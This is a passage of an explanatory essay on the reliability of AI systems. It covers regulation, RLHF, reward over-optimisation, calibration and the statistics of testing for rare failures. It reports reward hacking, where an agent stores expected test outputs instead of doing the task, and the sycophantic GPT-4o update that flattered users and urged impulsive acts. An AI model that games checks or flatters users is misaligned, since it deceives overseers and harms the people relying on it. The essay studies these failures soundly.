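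This doesn't exempt language models, because the process depends on tracing what software does back to written requirements. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that this may be difficult for systems that learn from data. It proposes using evidence about the training data, the system's robustness and its performance within a declared range of conditions.

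Medical device rules generally don't set a maximum failure rate. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a pacemaker and a sticking plaster can have very different limits. European law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, and to weigh the remaining risks against the benefit to patients.

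Banks in the United States have even more freedom. In April 2026 three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on the statistical models that banks use, for instance to score borrowers. The summary of the new guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, contains no numerical bar. A bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance. Generative and agentic AI fall outside it because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". This exclusion doesn't mean that the agencies consider a chatbot's mistakes harmless, and it may be temporary, since they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

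| Use | Numerical bar | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | About one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | The regulator |
| Safety functions under IEC 61508 | The SIL figures above | Engineers choose the level after analysing the risk |
| Medical devices in the EU | No general figure | The manufacturer, within the law and subject to outside review of riskier devices |
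| Statistical models in US banks | None in the OCC bulletin | The bank, with guidance that nobody enforces |
| Drafting emails or product descriptions | None | The firm or the writer |

### Europe's proposed aviation rules

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, partly to fit the EU AI Act into aviation law. EASA expects the rules to maintain the current level of safety, so AI would be compared with the whole existing system of crews, machines and procedures, not with a single pilot.

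EASA's proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning. In supervised learning, developers train a model on examples with known answers, such as photographs of runways with the obstacles marked. In unsupervised learning, the model finds patterns in unlabelled data. The proposal leaves reinforcement learning, knowledge-based techniques, hybrid systems and generative AI for later, according to the announcement reproduced in Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

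Language models are generative, so they fall outside the proposal. A slide by EASA representative Waller in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also appears to list them as hybrid AI, another excluded class. A chatbot tuned by RLHF also involves reinforcement learning.

EASA (2026) has since gone further in a non-binding draft concept paper, released in June 2026, that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from stored rules and facts) and automation with no human user present. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft also explicitly covers large language models but strictly limits how critical their tasks can be. Binding rules are some way off. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal will apply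 the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

AI systems that fall outside the proposal may still be allowed for some uses in aviation. EASA distinguishes tools by how far people rely on them. A tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, although EASA warns that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. An engineer could perhaps use a language model to draft a maintenance report that a colleague checks line by line. If the airline acts on the report without that check, EASA thinks the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

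### Fewer errors, but stranger ones

An AI system's reliability is harder to compare with that of people when the two make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose pharmacists make an error in one prescription in 1,000 and an AI system in one in 2,000. The pharmacists' errors are familiar, such as picking the wrong strength of the right drug, and nurses and patients catch 95% of them. The system's errors are less familiar. It might substitute a different drug and explain the choice fluently, so nurses and patients catch only half.

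Per 100,000 prescriptions, the pharmacists make 100 errors, of which five go uncaught. The system makes 50, of which 25 go uncaught. Assuming that the errors are equally harmful, the system does five times as much damage even though it makes half as many errors.

In such cases, Rabanser and colleagues prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That seems right while hospitals' defences are designed to catch human mistakes, but as a permanent rule it could lead to avoidable deaths. If nurses learned to catch 95% of the unpredictable system's errors, only 2.5 per 100,000 would get through, and insisting on a system that makes human-like mistakes would then double the harm. Some strange errors are also easier to catch than ordinary ones. For example, anyone would query a prescription for 10,000 tablets.

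A hospital should compare the harm that reaches patients, not the number of errors, and consider that many pharmacies may use the same system. If a pharmacist is wrong about a drug, she endangers her own customers, but a model can repeat the same mistake in every pharmacy on the same morning. Even if the yearly average were identical, a hundred poisonings in one day would overwhelm a hospital that could treat two a week.

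### A better average and a worse-off group

A system can also improve the average while serving some people worse. Suppose a telephone service fails 2% of its callers. A new AI system cuts failures to 1% for the 90% of callers who speak the main local language, but raises them to 4% for everyone else. The average falls to 1.3%, but out of a million calls, failures in the smaller group rise from 2,000 to 4,000.

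The new system meets a 2% limit on the overall failure rate and beats the old service on average. It also passes the net benefit test if every failure is equally harmful. It would fail if the 2% limit applied to each group. The reasonably practicable test gives the most useful answer because it prompts the firm to look for an alternative. If callers in the smaller group can keep the old service, the average failure rate drops to 1.1%, which is lower than if everyone used the new system, and nobody is worse off than before.

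That solution depends on identifying the group before the call goes wrong. If the firm can't, it has to decide whether to accept 2,000 more failures in the smaller group in exchange for 7,000 fewer overall. That might be acceptable for a cinema booking line, but on an emergency line it would be hard to justify doubling the danger to people who had no say in the change.

A rule that no group may ever do worse can raise false alarms when nothing has changed. If a firm runs independent checks on 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one. A workable rule would name the important groups in advance and limit how much worse any of them may do.

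### Where the premise holds

The first premise holds for uses where a failure can kill or ruin someone and takes effect before anyone can stop it. The clearest cases are flight controls and emergency shutdown systems, which have correspondingly strict numerical reliability requirements. The premise also holds for an agent that sets drug doses or moves large sums without approval, even if no regulator has set a figure. When the benefit is a few dollars per request and the possible loss is in the millions, f* is tiny.

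The premise is false for most drafting, brainstorming and summarising of material the user already knows, and for small refunds that a firm can reverse. A failure rate of 1% or even 4% may be acceptable for these uses, and an unhelpful answer often wastes no more than the time it takes to read.

You can't tell from a task's name which group it belongs to. Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte report for the Australian government that contained references to works that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a court. Writing the report was a drafting task, which has no numerical threshold for reliability, but a government might have relied on it. They also cite an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline could compensate the customer for that mistake, but a similar one about whether a meal contains nuts could kill someone.

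The sceptic's premise should therefore be applied to tasks rather than whole industries. A hospital can tolerate clumsy appointment letters but not wrong doses, and an airline can tolerate more errors at the booking desk than in the cockpit. Almost every industry has some tasks that require less reliability, so a system could spread across all of them without ever meeting aviation's standard. The premise does rule out giving a system the most dangerous tasks in those industries just because it performs well on average.

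## How feedback training raises and lowers reliability

A pretrained model may answer a customer's question with more questions, which is no use to a bank. Feedback training corrects this, so it begins with a large gain in reliability. The sceptic's second premise is that the most dangerous tasks require much more reliability than this gain provides.

### What feedback training improves

The contractors' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 reflected the combined effect of imitation and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of reinforcement learning separately. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, to imitate good answers, then trained it further with a form of RLHF. GPT-4 compared the two versions on 100 new prompts. It judged the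 RLHF-trained version more helpful on 87 prompts and less helpful on 11, and more harmless on 85 and less harmless on 7.

Feedback training probably also helps models follow company policies. It may explain part of the steep fall in violations that Rabanser and colleagues found on the airline tasks, although the models they compared also differ in many other ways.

How often a model's answers win comparisons is weak evidence of how often the model fails, because a winning answer can still recommend a dangerous dose. GPT-4 is also trained on human feedback, so when it judges the comparisons, it may favor the same wrong answers that human raters do.

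### Raters who disagree

A model can learn a standard from its raters only if they share one. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers to invented users with mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 answers each. After a joint 90-minute session on the rating scales, the psychiatrists separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and likelihood of harm.

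The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised it to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers concerning ADHD.

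Much of the disagreement came from different standards. For example, when rating how clearly an answer set out the limits of an AI system, Psychiatrist C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4, so averaging their scores gives those 163 answers a 3, a score neither psychiatrist chose.

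This result is probably less damaging to RLHF than it looks. The intraclass correlation that Jafari and colleagues used counts a rater's general strictness as disagreement, but a reward model learns from comparisons, and a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same answer. The four models may also have written answers of similar quality, which would leave little variation for raters to agree on. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States also can't represent the whole profession.

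This disagreement makes it hard to state a failure rate. More than nine in ten answers fall short on boundaries by C's standard, while few or none do by A's. Hiring 300 more psychiatrists would give a more precise average of these opinions, but the hospital would still have to choose a standard.

### Optimising against an imperfect score

A reward model is most accurate on answers similar to those it was trained on. The more strongly a language model is then trained to produce high-scoring answers, the more often it produces answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so a language model trained on it could raise its score by apologising.

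Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against them, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

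They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the gold score R followed these formulas, where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

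If a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the first formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 10,000 would give a lower gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like stopping the training early, and it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding about the penalty may depend on their settings.

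Their experiment leaves out the errors human raters can make when they misjudge what they see, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it.

Methods such as DPO, which skip the separate reward model, also suffer from over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. According to a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimisation can begin before these methods complete one pass through the training data.

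More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √log M, doubling it requires raising M to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. A plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well, and on that curve going from a thousand comparisons to a million would double the gain.

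They also proved an upper limit on the gain:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here Δ is the gain in the average true score, σ is the spread of true scores among possible answers, K is the permitted divergence from the starting model, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies no matter how developers fit the reward model, because it arises from the small number of answers the comparisons cover. It assumes that true scores follow a bell curve and that developers choose the comparisons in advance. Developers who collect new comparisons as the model improves may be able to beat it.

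Random mistakes by raters did less harm. In one set of runs, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference, and the trend was the same. Persistent differences between raters, like those between psychiatrists A and C, are harder to fix because new labels from the same two people would repeat them.

Repeated rounds of feedback also bring diminishing returns. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds b·d·log k to the gold score. Going from one round to ten would therefore add as much as going from ten to a hundred. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports the same pattern.

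An imperfect reward model doesn't always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model scores every answer too high by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors favour the answers that training makes more common.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cut a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 320 held-out examples by 43 percentage points. It turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and had more citations and legal jargon, so a hurried client might well have preferred them. Early in training, accuracy on a smaller held-out set fell from 50% to 33% while the divergence from the starting model stayed below 0.01, so a tight limit on divergence would not have prevented the damage.

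### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

People also tend to reward answers that agree with them. In April 2025 this affected ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This behaviour is usually called sycophancy.

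OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

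The updated model went through four kinds of checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testing | Long conversations with experienced staff | Some testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
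| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions about subjects such as suicide | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | Button clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI had to choose between its testers' unease and its good numbers. It went with the numbers, and later called this the wrong decision.

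The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same button clicks that the training had rewarded, so flattery would improve the results of both. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it.

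OpenAI published no measurements of the thumbs signal's effect and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so these accounts don't show how much the signal contributed to the sycophancy. If the main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy, though, feedback training can reduce the behaviour as well as cause it. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when user tests look good.

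### Guessing and calibration

Training can also teach a model to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the way developers grade answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who train or select models for the highest score will end up with models that guess.

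Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering improves the model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. Their argument applies most directly to benchmarks and automatically checked rewards. Human raters could reward an honest "I don't know", but they first have to notice that the confident alternative is wrong.

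RLHF can damage calibration in another way, through its own objective. In the idealised version of the training that Aouad and colleagues also simulate, the final model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on its reward:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives one diagnosis a probability of 70% and another 30%, and each is right that often. If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores the first diagnosis 0.3 points higher, perhaps because it reads better, the trained model gives it a probability of 98%, even though it is still right only 70% of the time.

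OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4's calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before the later stages of training to 0.074 after them.

These are probabilities inside the model, but a doctor usually sees the confidence that the model states in words. Developers can train this stated confidence directly, for example by rewarding a good Brier score, so poor calibration results from what they choose to reward.

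### What an average leaves out

Even a perfect reward model would leave the problem of rare disasters, because RLHF maximises an average. Suppose model A always gives answers worth 1 point. Model B gives slightly nicer answers worth 1.01 points, except that one answer in 10,000 is a disaster worth −50. Their averages are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 1 \times 1.00 = 1.000\\
\text{B:}\quad & 0.9999 \times 1.01 + 0.0001 \times (-50) \approx 1.005
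\end{aligned}$$

The training objective prefers model B, which would cause about 100 disasters a day in a service with a million daily requests.

A real reward model would probably deduct far fewer than 50 points. Raters who compare two answers record which is better, but usually not by how much, so an answer with a clumsy sentence can be marked worse in the same way as one that recommends a fatal dose. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that scores the worse answer five points lower already predicts the raters' choice with 99.3% confidence, and further training barely widens the gap.

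Training also can't correct a failure that never comes up. If a model wrote one answer to each of InstructGPT's 31,000 reinforcement-learning prompts, a failure that happens once in 100,000 answers would have a 73% chance of never appearing. Developers can make such failures more likely to come up in training by searching for prompts that cause disasters. Training on those prompts makes the failures they find rarer, but it sets no limit on the ones they miss.

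### Replacing opinions with checks and rules

Automatically checked rewards avoid both rater disagreement and sycophancy wherever a program can check the result. For example, flattery doesn't affect whether code passes a set of tests, and the same code normally gets the same result every time.

A system can pass a check without doing the job. If a coding agent has access to tests that try three inputs, it can store the three expected outputs instead of writing the calculation. Srivastava and Aggarwal list this kind of exploitation, known as reward hacking, among the persistent problems of reinforcement learning for language models. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which a change to a system's prompt raised a score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt did this by copying wording, and the system became no more precise at identifying defects.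 The gain came from a prompt change, which shows that a system can exploit a score without feedback training.

Developers can also write down what they want, as in Constitutional AI, where a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. A written rule could settle the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries. If a hospital requires every answer to include a notice that it comes from an AI, a receptionist could check for the notice, but a rule like this is much harder to write for empathy.

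When an AI system applies the rules, it may share the faults of the model it judges. Dung and Mai cite evidence that AI feedback can work even when the judge and the model being trained come from the same starting model. But if both have the same error about a drug interaction, the judge will probably miss it.

### Training with a limit on harm

Chittepu and colleagues offer a more ambitious reply, a method called high-confidence safe RLHF. It uses two sets of human comparisons, one recording which answer is more helpful and the other which is more harmful. Developers fit a reward model to the first set and a cost model to the second, with more harmful answers getting higher cost scores. A clear, detailed guide to poisoning someone can then get a high reward and a high cost, whereas a single score combining helpfulness and harm might be average.

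Before training, the developers set some prompts aside. They train the language model on the rest to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average harm score, plus a margin, below a limit. They add the margin because a model tends to look safer on the prompts used to tune it than on new ones.

The final step is a statistical test. The developers run the finished model on the m prompts they put aside, score each answer with the cost model, and calculate an upper bound on the true average cost:

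$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost in the test, s is the standard deviation, δ is the chance of error that the developers will accept, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. If U is zero or less, the method releases the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to an older model.

Suppose the average cost is −0.10, the standard deviation is 2 and δ is 10%. With 4,000 prompts, U is −0.10 + 1.28 × 2/√4000, or about −0.06, and the model passes. With 100 prompts, U is about +0.16, and the same model fails. The test sensibly fails a model when there is too little evidence to pass it, and ordinary RLHF has no similar test.

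In 30 trials with a small model and δ at 10%, the method never released a model whose average cost was above the limit, but 30 trials are too few to show that the error rate is much below 10%. The team also compared it with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with separate reward and cost models but no final test. In the only run of this comparison, Safe RLHF produced a model that broke the limit at the two strictest of five limits, and the new method did not.

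The guarantee requires test prompts that are independent of one another and come from the same mix that users will send. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that it can weaken if users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. The t-test also assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for thousands of ordinary scores but less so when one answer in 10,000 is extremely harmful.

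The guarantee also covers only harm as measured by the cost model. If the cost model gives a low score to a confident recommendation of the wrong drug, that answer will pass the test as safe.

Even with a perfect cost model, the limit applies only to the average cost. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of +20, the average is −0.79. A model could therefore easily meet the limit even though 1% of its answers are very harmful.

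The limit of zero is hard to interpret because comparisons determine only the differences between costs, not which costs count as harmful. Safe RLHF added terms that raise the costs of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out.

A hospital could fix some of these weaknesses by having doctors score each answer to the test prompts 1 if it meets a written definition of failure and 0 otherwise. The average score would then be the failure rate. The hospital could calculate an upper bound on that rate, using a formula better suited to rare events than the t-test, and compare that bound with the rate it tolerates.

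### Does the fault lie with feedback training?

Many of the defects come from how developers currently use feedback. Developers can keep training on human judgements but give less weight to approval clicks, check for sycophancy before release, report how much their raters agree, and reward models for admitting when they don't know something.

Two limits would remain. A finite set of comparisons gives limited information about which answers are good, and maximising an average does not cap rare failures. Other training methods share these limits. Automated checks can also miss what people care about, and pretraining and imitation also optimise averages. A firm that chose another method over RLHF would still have no guarantee of a low failure rate.

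The sceptic's second premise is therefore true, but it doesn't show that any particular system fails often. A feedback-trained model might already be reliable enough for a given job, but a buyer can't infer that from how the developer trained it. Even the guarantee from Chittepu and colleagues comes from the final test, which would be equally valid for a model trained in any other way.

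## What testing can show about rare failures

A buyer who can't infer a system's failure rate from its training can try to measure it by testing. The sceptic's third premise is that no feasible test is large enough to show the very low failure rates that dangerous tasks require.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its requests, and a tester draws n requests at random from the mix that users send. Each request succeeds with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean test, the usual convention is to rule out every value of p that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the solution of

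$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 520 trials without a failure, the exact formula gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.57%, or one failure in 174 requests.

The 0.57% bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in 95% of 520-trial tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%. If the tester sees one failure in 520 trials, the bound rises to about 0.9%.

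The rule gives the test size needed for an acceptable failure rate. The first and last rows of this table use the break-even rates for a request worth $2 when a failure costs $50 or $2 million.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 3.8% (a failure costs $50) | 78 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 |
| 0.0001% (a failure costs $2 million) | 3 million |

If a person needs five minutes to check each answer, the test for the $50 failure takes less than a day. The test for the $2 million failure takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

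Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often an unsafe model would pass a safety test. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would answer all 520 without a failure 59% of the time. To bring that chance below 5%, a tester needs about 3,000 prompts, compared with 299 if the model fails once in 100. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

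Comparing two models takes even more prompts. Kaur estimates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version has halved a 1% failure rate. With AdvBench, the chance is only 23%. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time and still not know whether the latest version is an improvement.

### Rates that are too low to test

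Kaur also worked out how rare a failure has to be before no affordable test provides much evidence about it. Imagine that a model either fails at an unacceptable rate p or at an acceptable rate of half that. A clean test is more likely if the model is acceptable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how much a clean result should change anyone's mind:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}$$

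For p = 1 in 1,000 and 520 prompts with no failures, Λ is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should lower their estimate of the chance of the unacceptable rate only from 50% to 44%. For p = 1 in 100, the same result lowers it from 50% to 7%.

Now suppose the tester can afford at most N trials and wants a clean result to multiply the odds of the unacceptable rate by τ or less. The lowest rate for which this is possible is

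$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln\tau}{N(1-r)}$$

where r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one, or ½ in this example. With 100,000 trials and the modest aim of halving the odds, the boundary is about 1.4 failures in 100,000. If the tester wants to cut the odds a hundredfold, it is about one in 11,000. For failures rarer than this, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

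The boundary depends on the testing budget. A company that can run ten million trials instead of 100,000 can test for failures a hundred times rarer. The boundary also depends on the choice of r, since distinguishing a rate from half that rate is harder than distinguishing it from a rate near zero.

### When trials are not independent

These formulas assume that trials are approximately independent, but many test sets contain groups of similar prompts. If a model refuses one request for a bomb recipe, it will probably refuse the next 24 versions of it too. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

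$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones, and the bound after a clean test rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur describes the correction as a rough approximation and recommends a model of the correlation for formal reporting.

A tester also has to be clear about what counts as a trial. Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, where four of 328 prompts led to an answer that was more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. The published figures therefore don't give the rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users.

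Asking the same question repeatedly can reveal failures that happen only some of the time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models about 225 prompts on risky subjects and collected up to 100 answers to each. On some prompts, the models alternated between refusing and complying. Models that looked similar after three answers per prompt turned out to have failure rates that differed by as much as a factor of two. In a preliminary experiment on one small model, 5.5% of answers were failures even with the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero, and 7.6% were failures at a temperature of 1.

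Testing each prompt only three times often misses unstable prompts. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass three tries in a row 86% of the time, but a hundred in a row only 0.6% of the time. Broadwater concludes that testing with few repeats systematically underestimates the failure rate, but that seems wrong, because a failure rate calculated from three answers per prompt is correct on average.

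Repeating a prompt adds less information about the overall failure rate than testing a new one. If answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5, then 100 answers to each of 225 prompts would estimate that rate only about as precisely as 450 independent trials. A hospital should repeat the questions where an occasional wrong answer could kill someone, and spend the rest of its testing budget on new ones.

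### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers made the sceptic's argument long before today's chatbots. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

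Developers could try to do better by fixing each fault as they find it and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. For one program, the trend implied that developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Progress slows because common faults tend to show up first. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report that after 40 failures and repairs of a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time they expected before the next failure. After 130, the ratio was 70. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

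Littlewood and Strigini derive a simple rule for software that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. If an assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is

$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the software has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. An assessor would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to give the software a 50% chance of another billion. She can start with a more favourable view, for instance because of how the developers built the software. But if she tests it for only 1,000 hours and then claims it will run for a million without failure, she must essentially have believed that before the test began.

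The aircraft figures don't apply directly to language models. Flight software may process ten inputs a second, so a tiny chance of failure per flight requires a far smaller one per input. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to wait 1.3 years for the first failure instead of a million years. A chatbot that a patient consults once a day is closer to this slower system, provided that the requirement limits the risk to each patient and not the total harm. Even then, somebody would have to mark about 400 million test answers.

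Checking a system's answers may now be harder than running enough tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about whether the test equipment and answer checking can be trusted matter more. If an automatic checker randomly misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no recorded failures doubles. But if it misses every error about one particular drug interaction, no number of trials will reveal those errors.

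Littlewood and Strigini's work is often cited as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They deny ever setting one, and think it would be absurd to apply the same limit to every system. How low a failure rate a firm can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing the firm will pay for.

### What driverless cars needed

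Driverless cars have been through a similar argument, although their developers don't train them mainly on human feedback. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the rule of three gives

$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

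without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since produced evidence about injuries. In a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or worse injuries than they would expect from human drivers in the same places. This is Waymo's own research, and the comparison depends on estimates of how often human drivers crash, but a difference that large would be hard to explain by chance.

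The same distance provides much less evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 56.7 million miles of ordinary driving would involve about 0.6 deaths. A fleet no safer than the average driver would therefore have a 54% chance of having no deaths over that distance.

Waymo's record suggests that firms can learn a lot by counting harms that are serious but not extremely rare. A bank could count small wrong payments before it had enough data to estimate the rate of ruinous ones. It would still have to find out whether the two have the same causes, because an AI agent might make fewer small errors than a clerk but occasionally empty an account, which a clerk would never do.

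Waymo also collected this evidence by carrying passengers without a driver, so members of the public bore some of the risk. Littlewood and Strigini think society might accept a less strict requirement early in a system's life, but they want people to treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. A firm shouldn't present it as something its tests have proved.

### Searching where failures cluster

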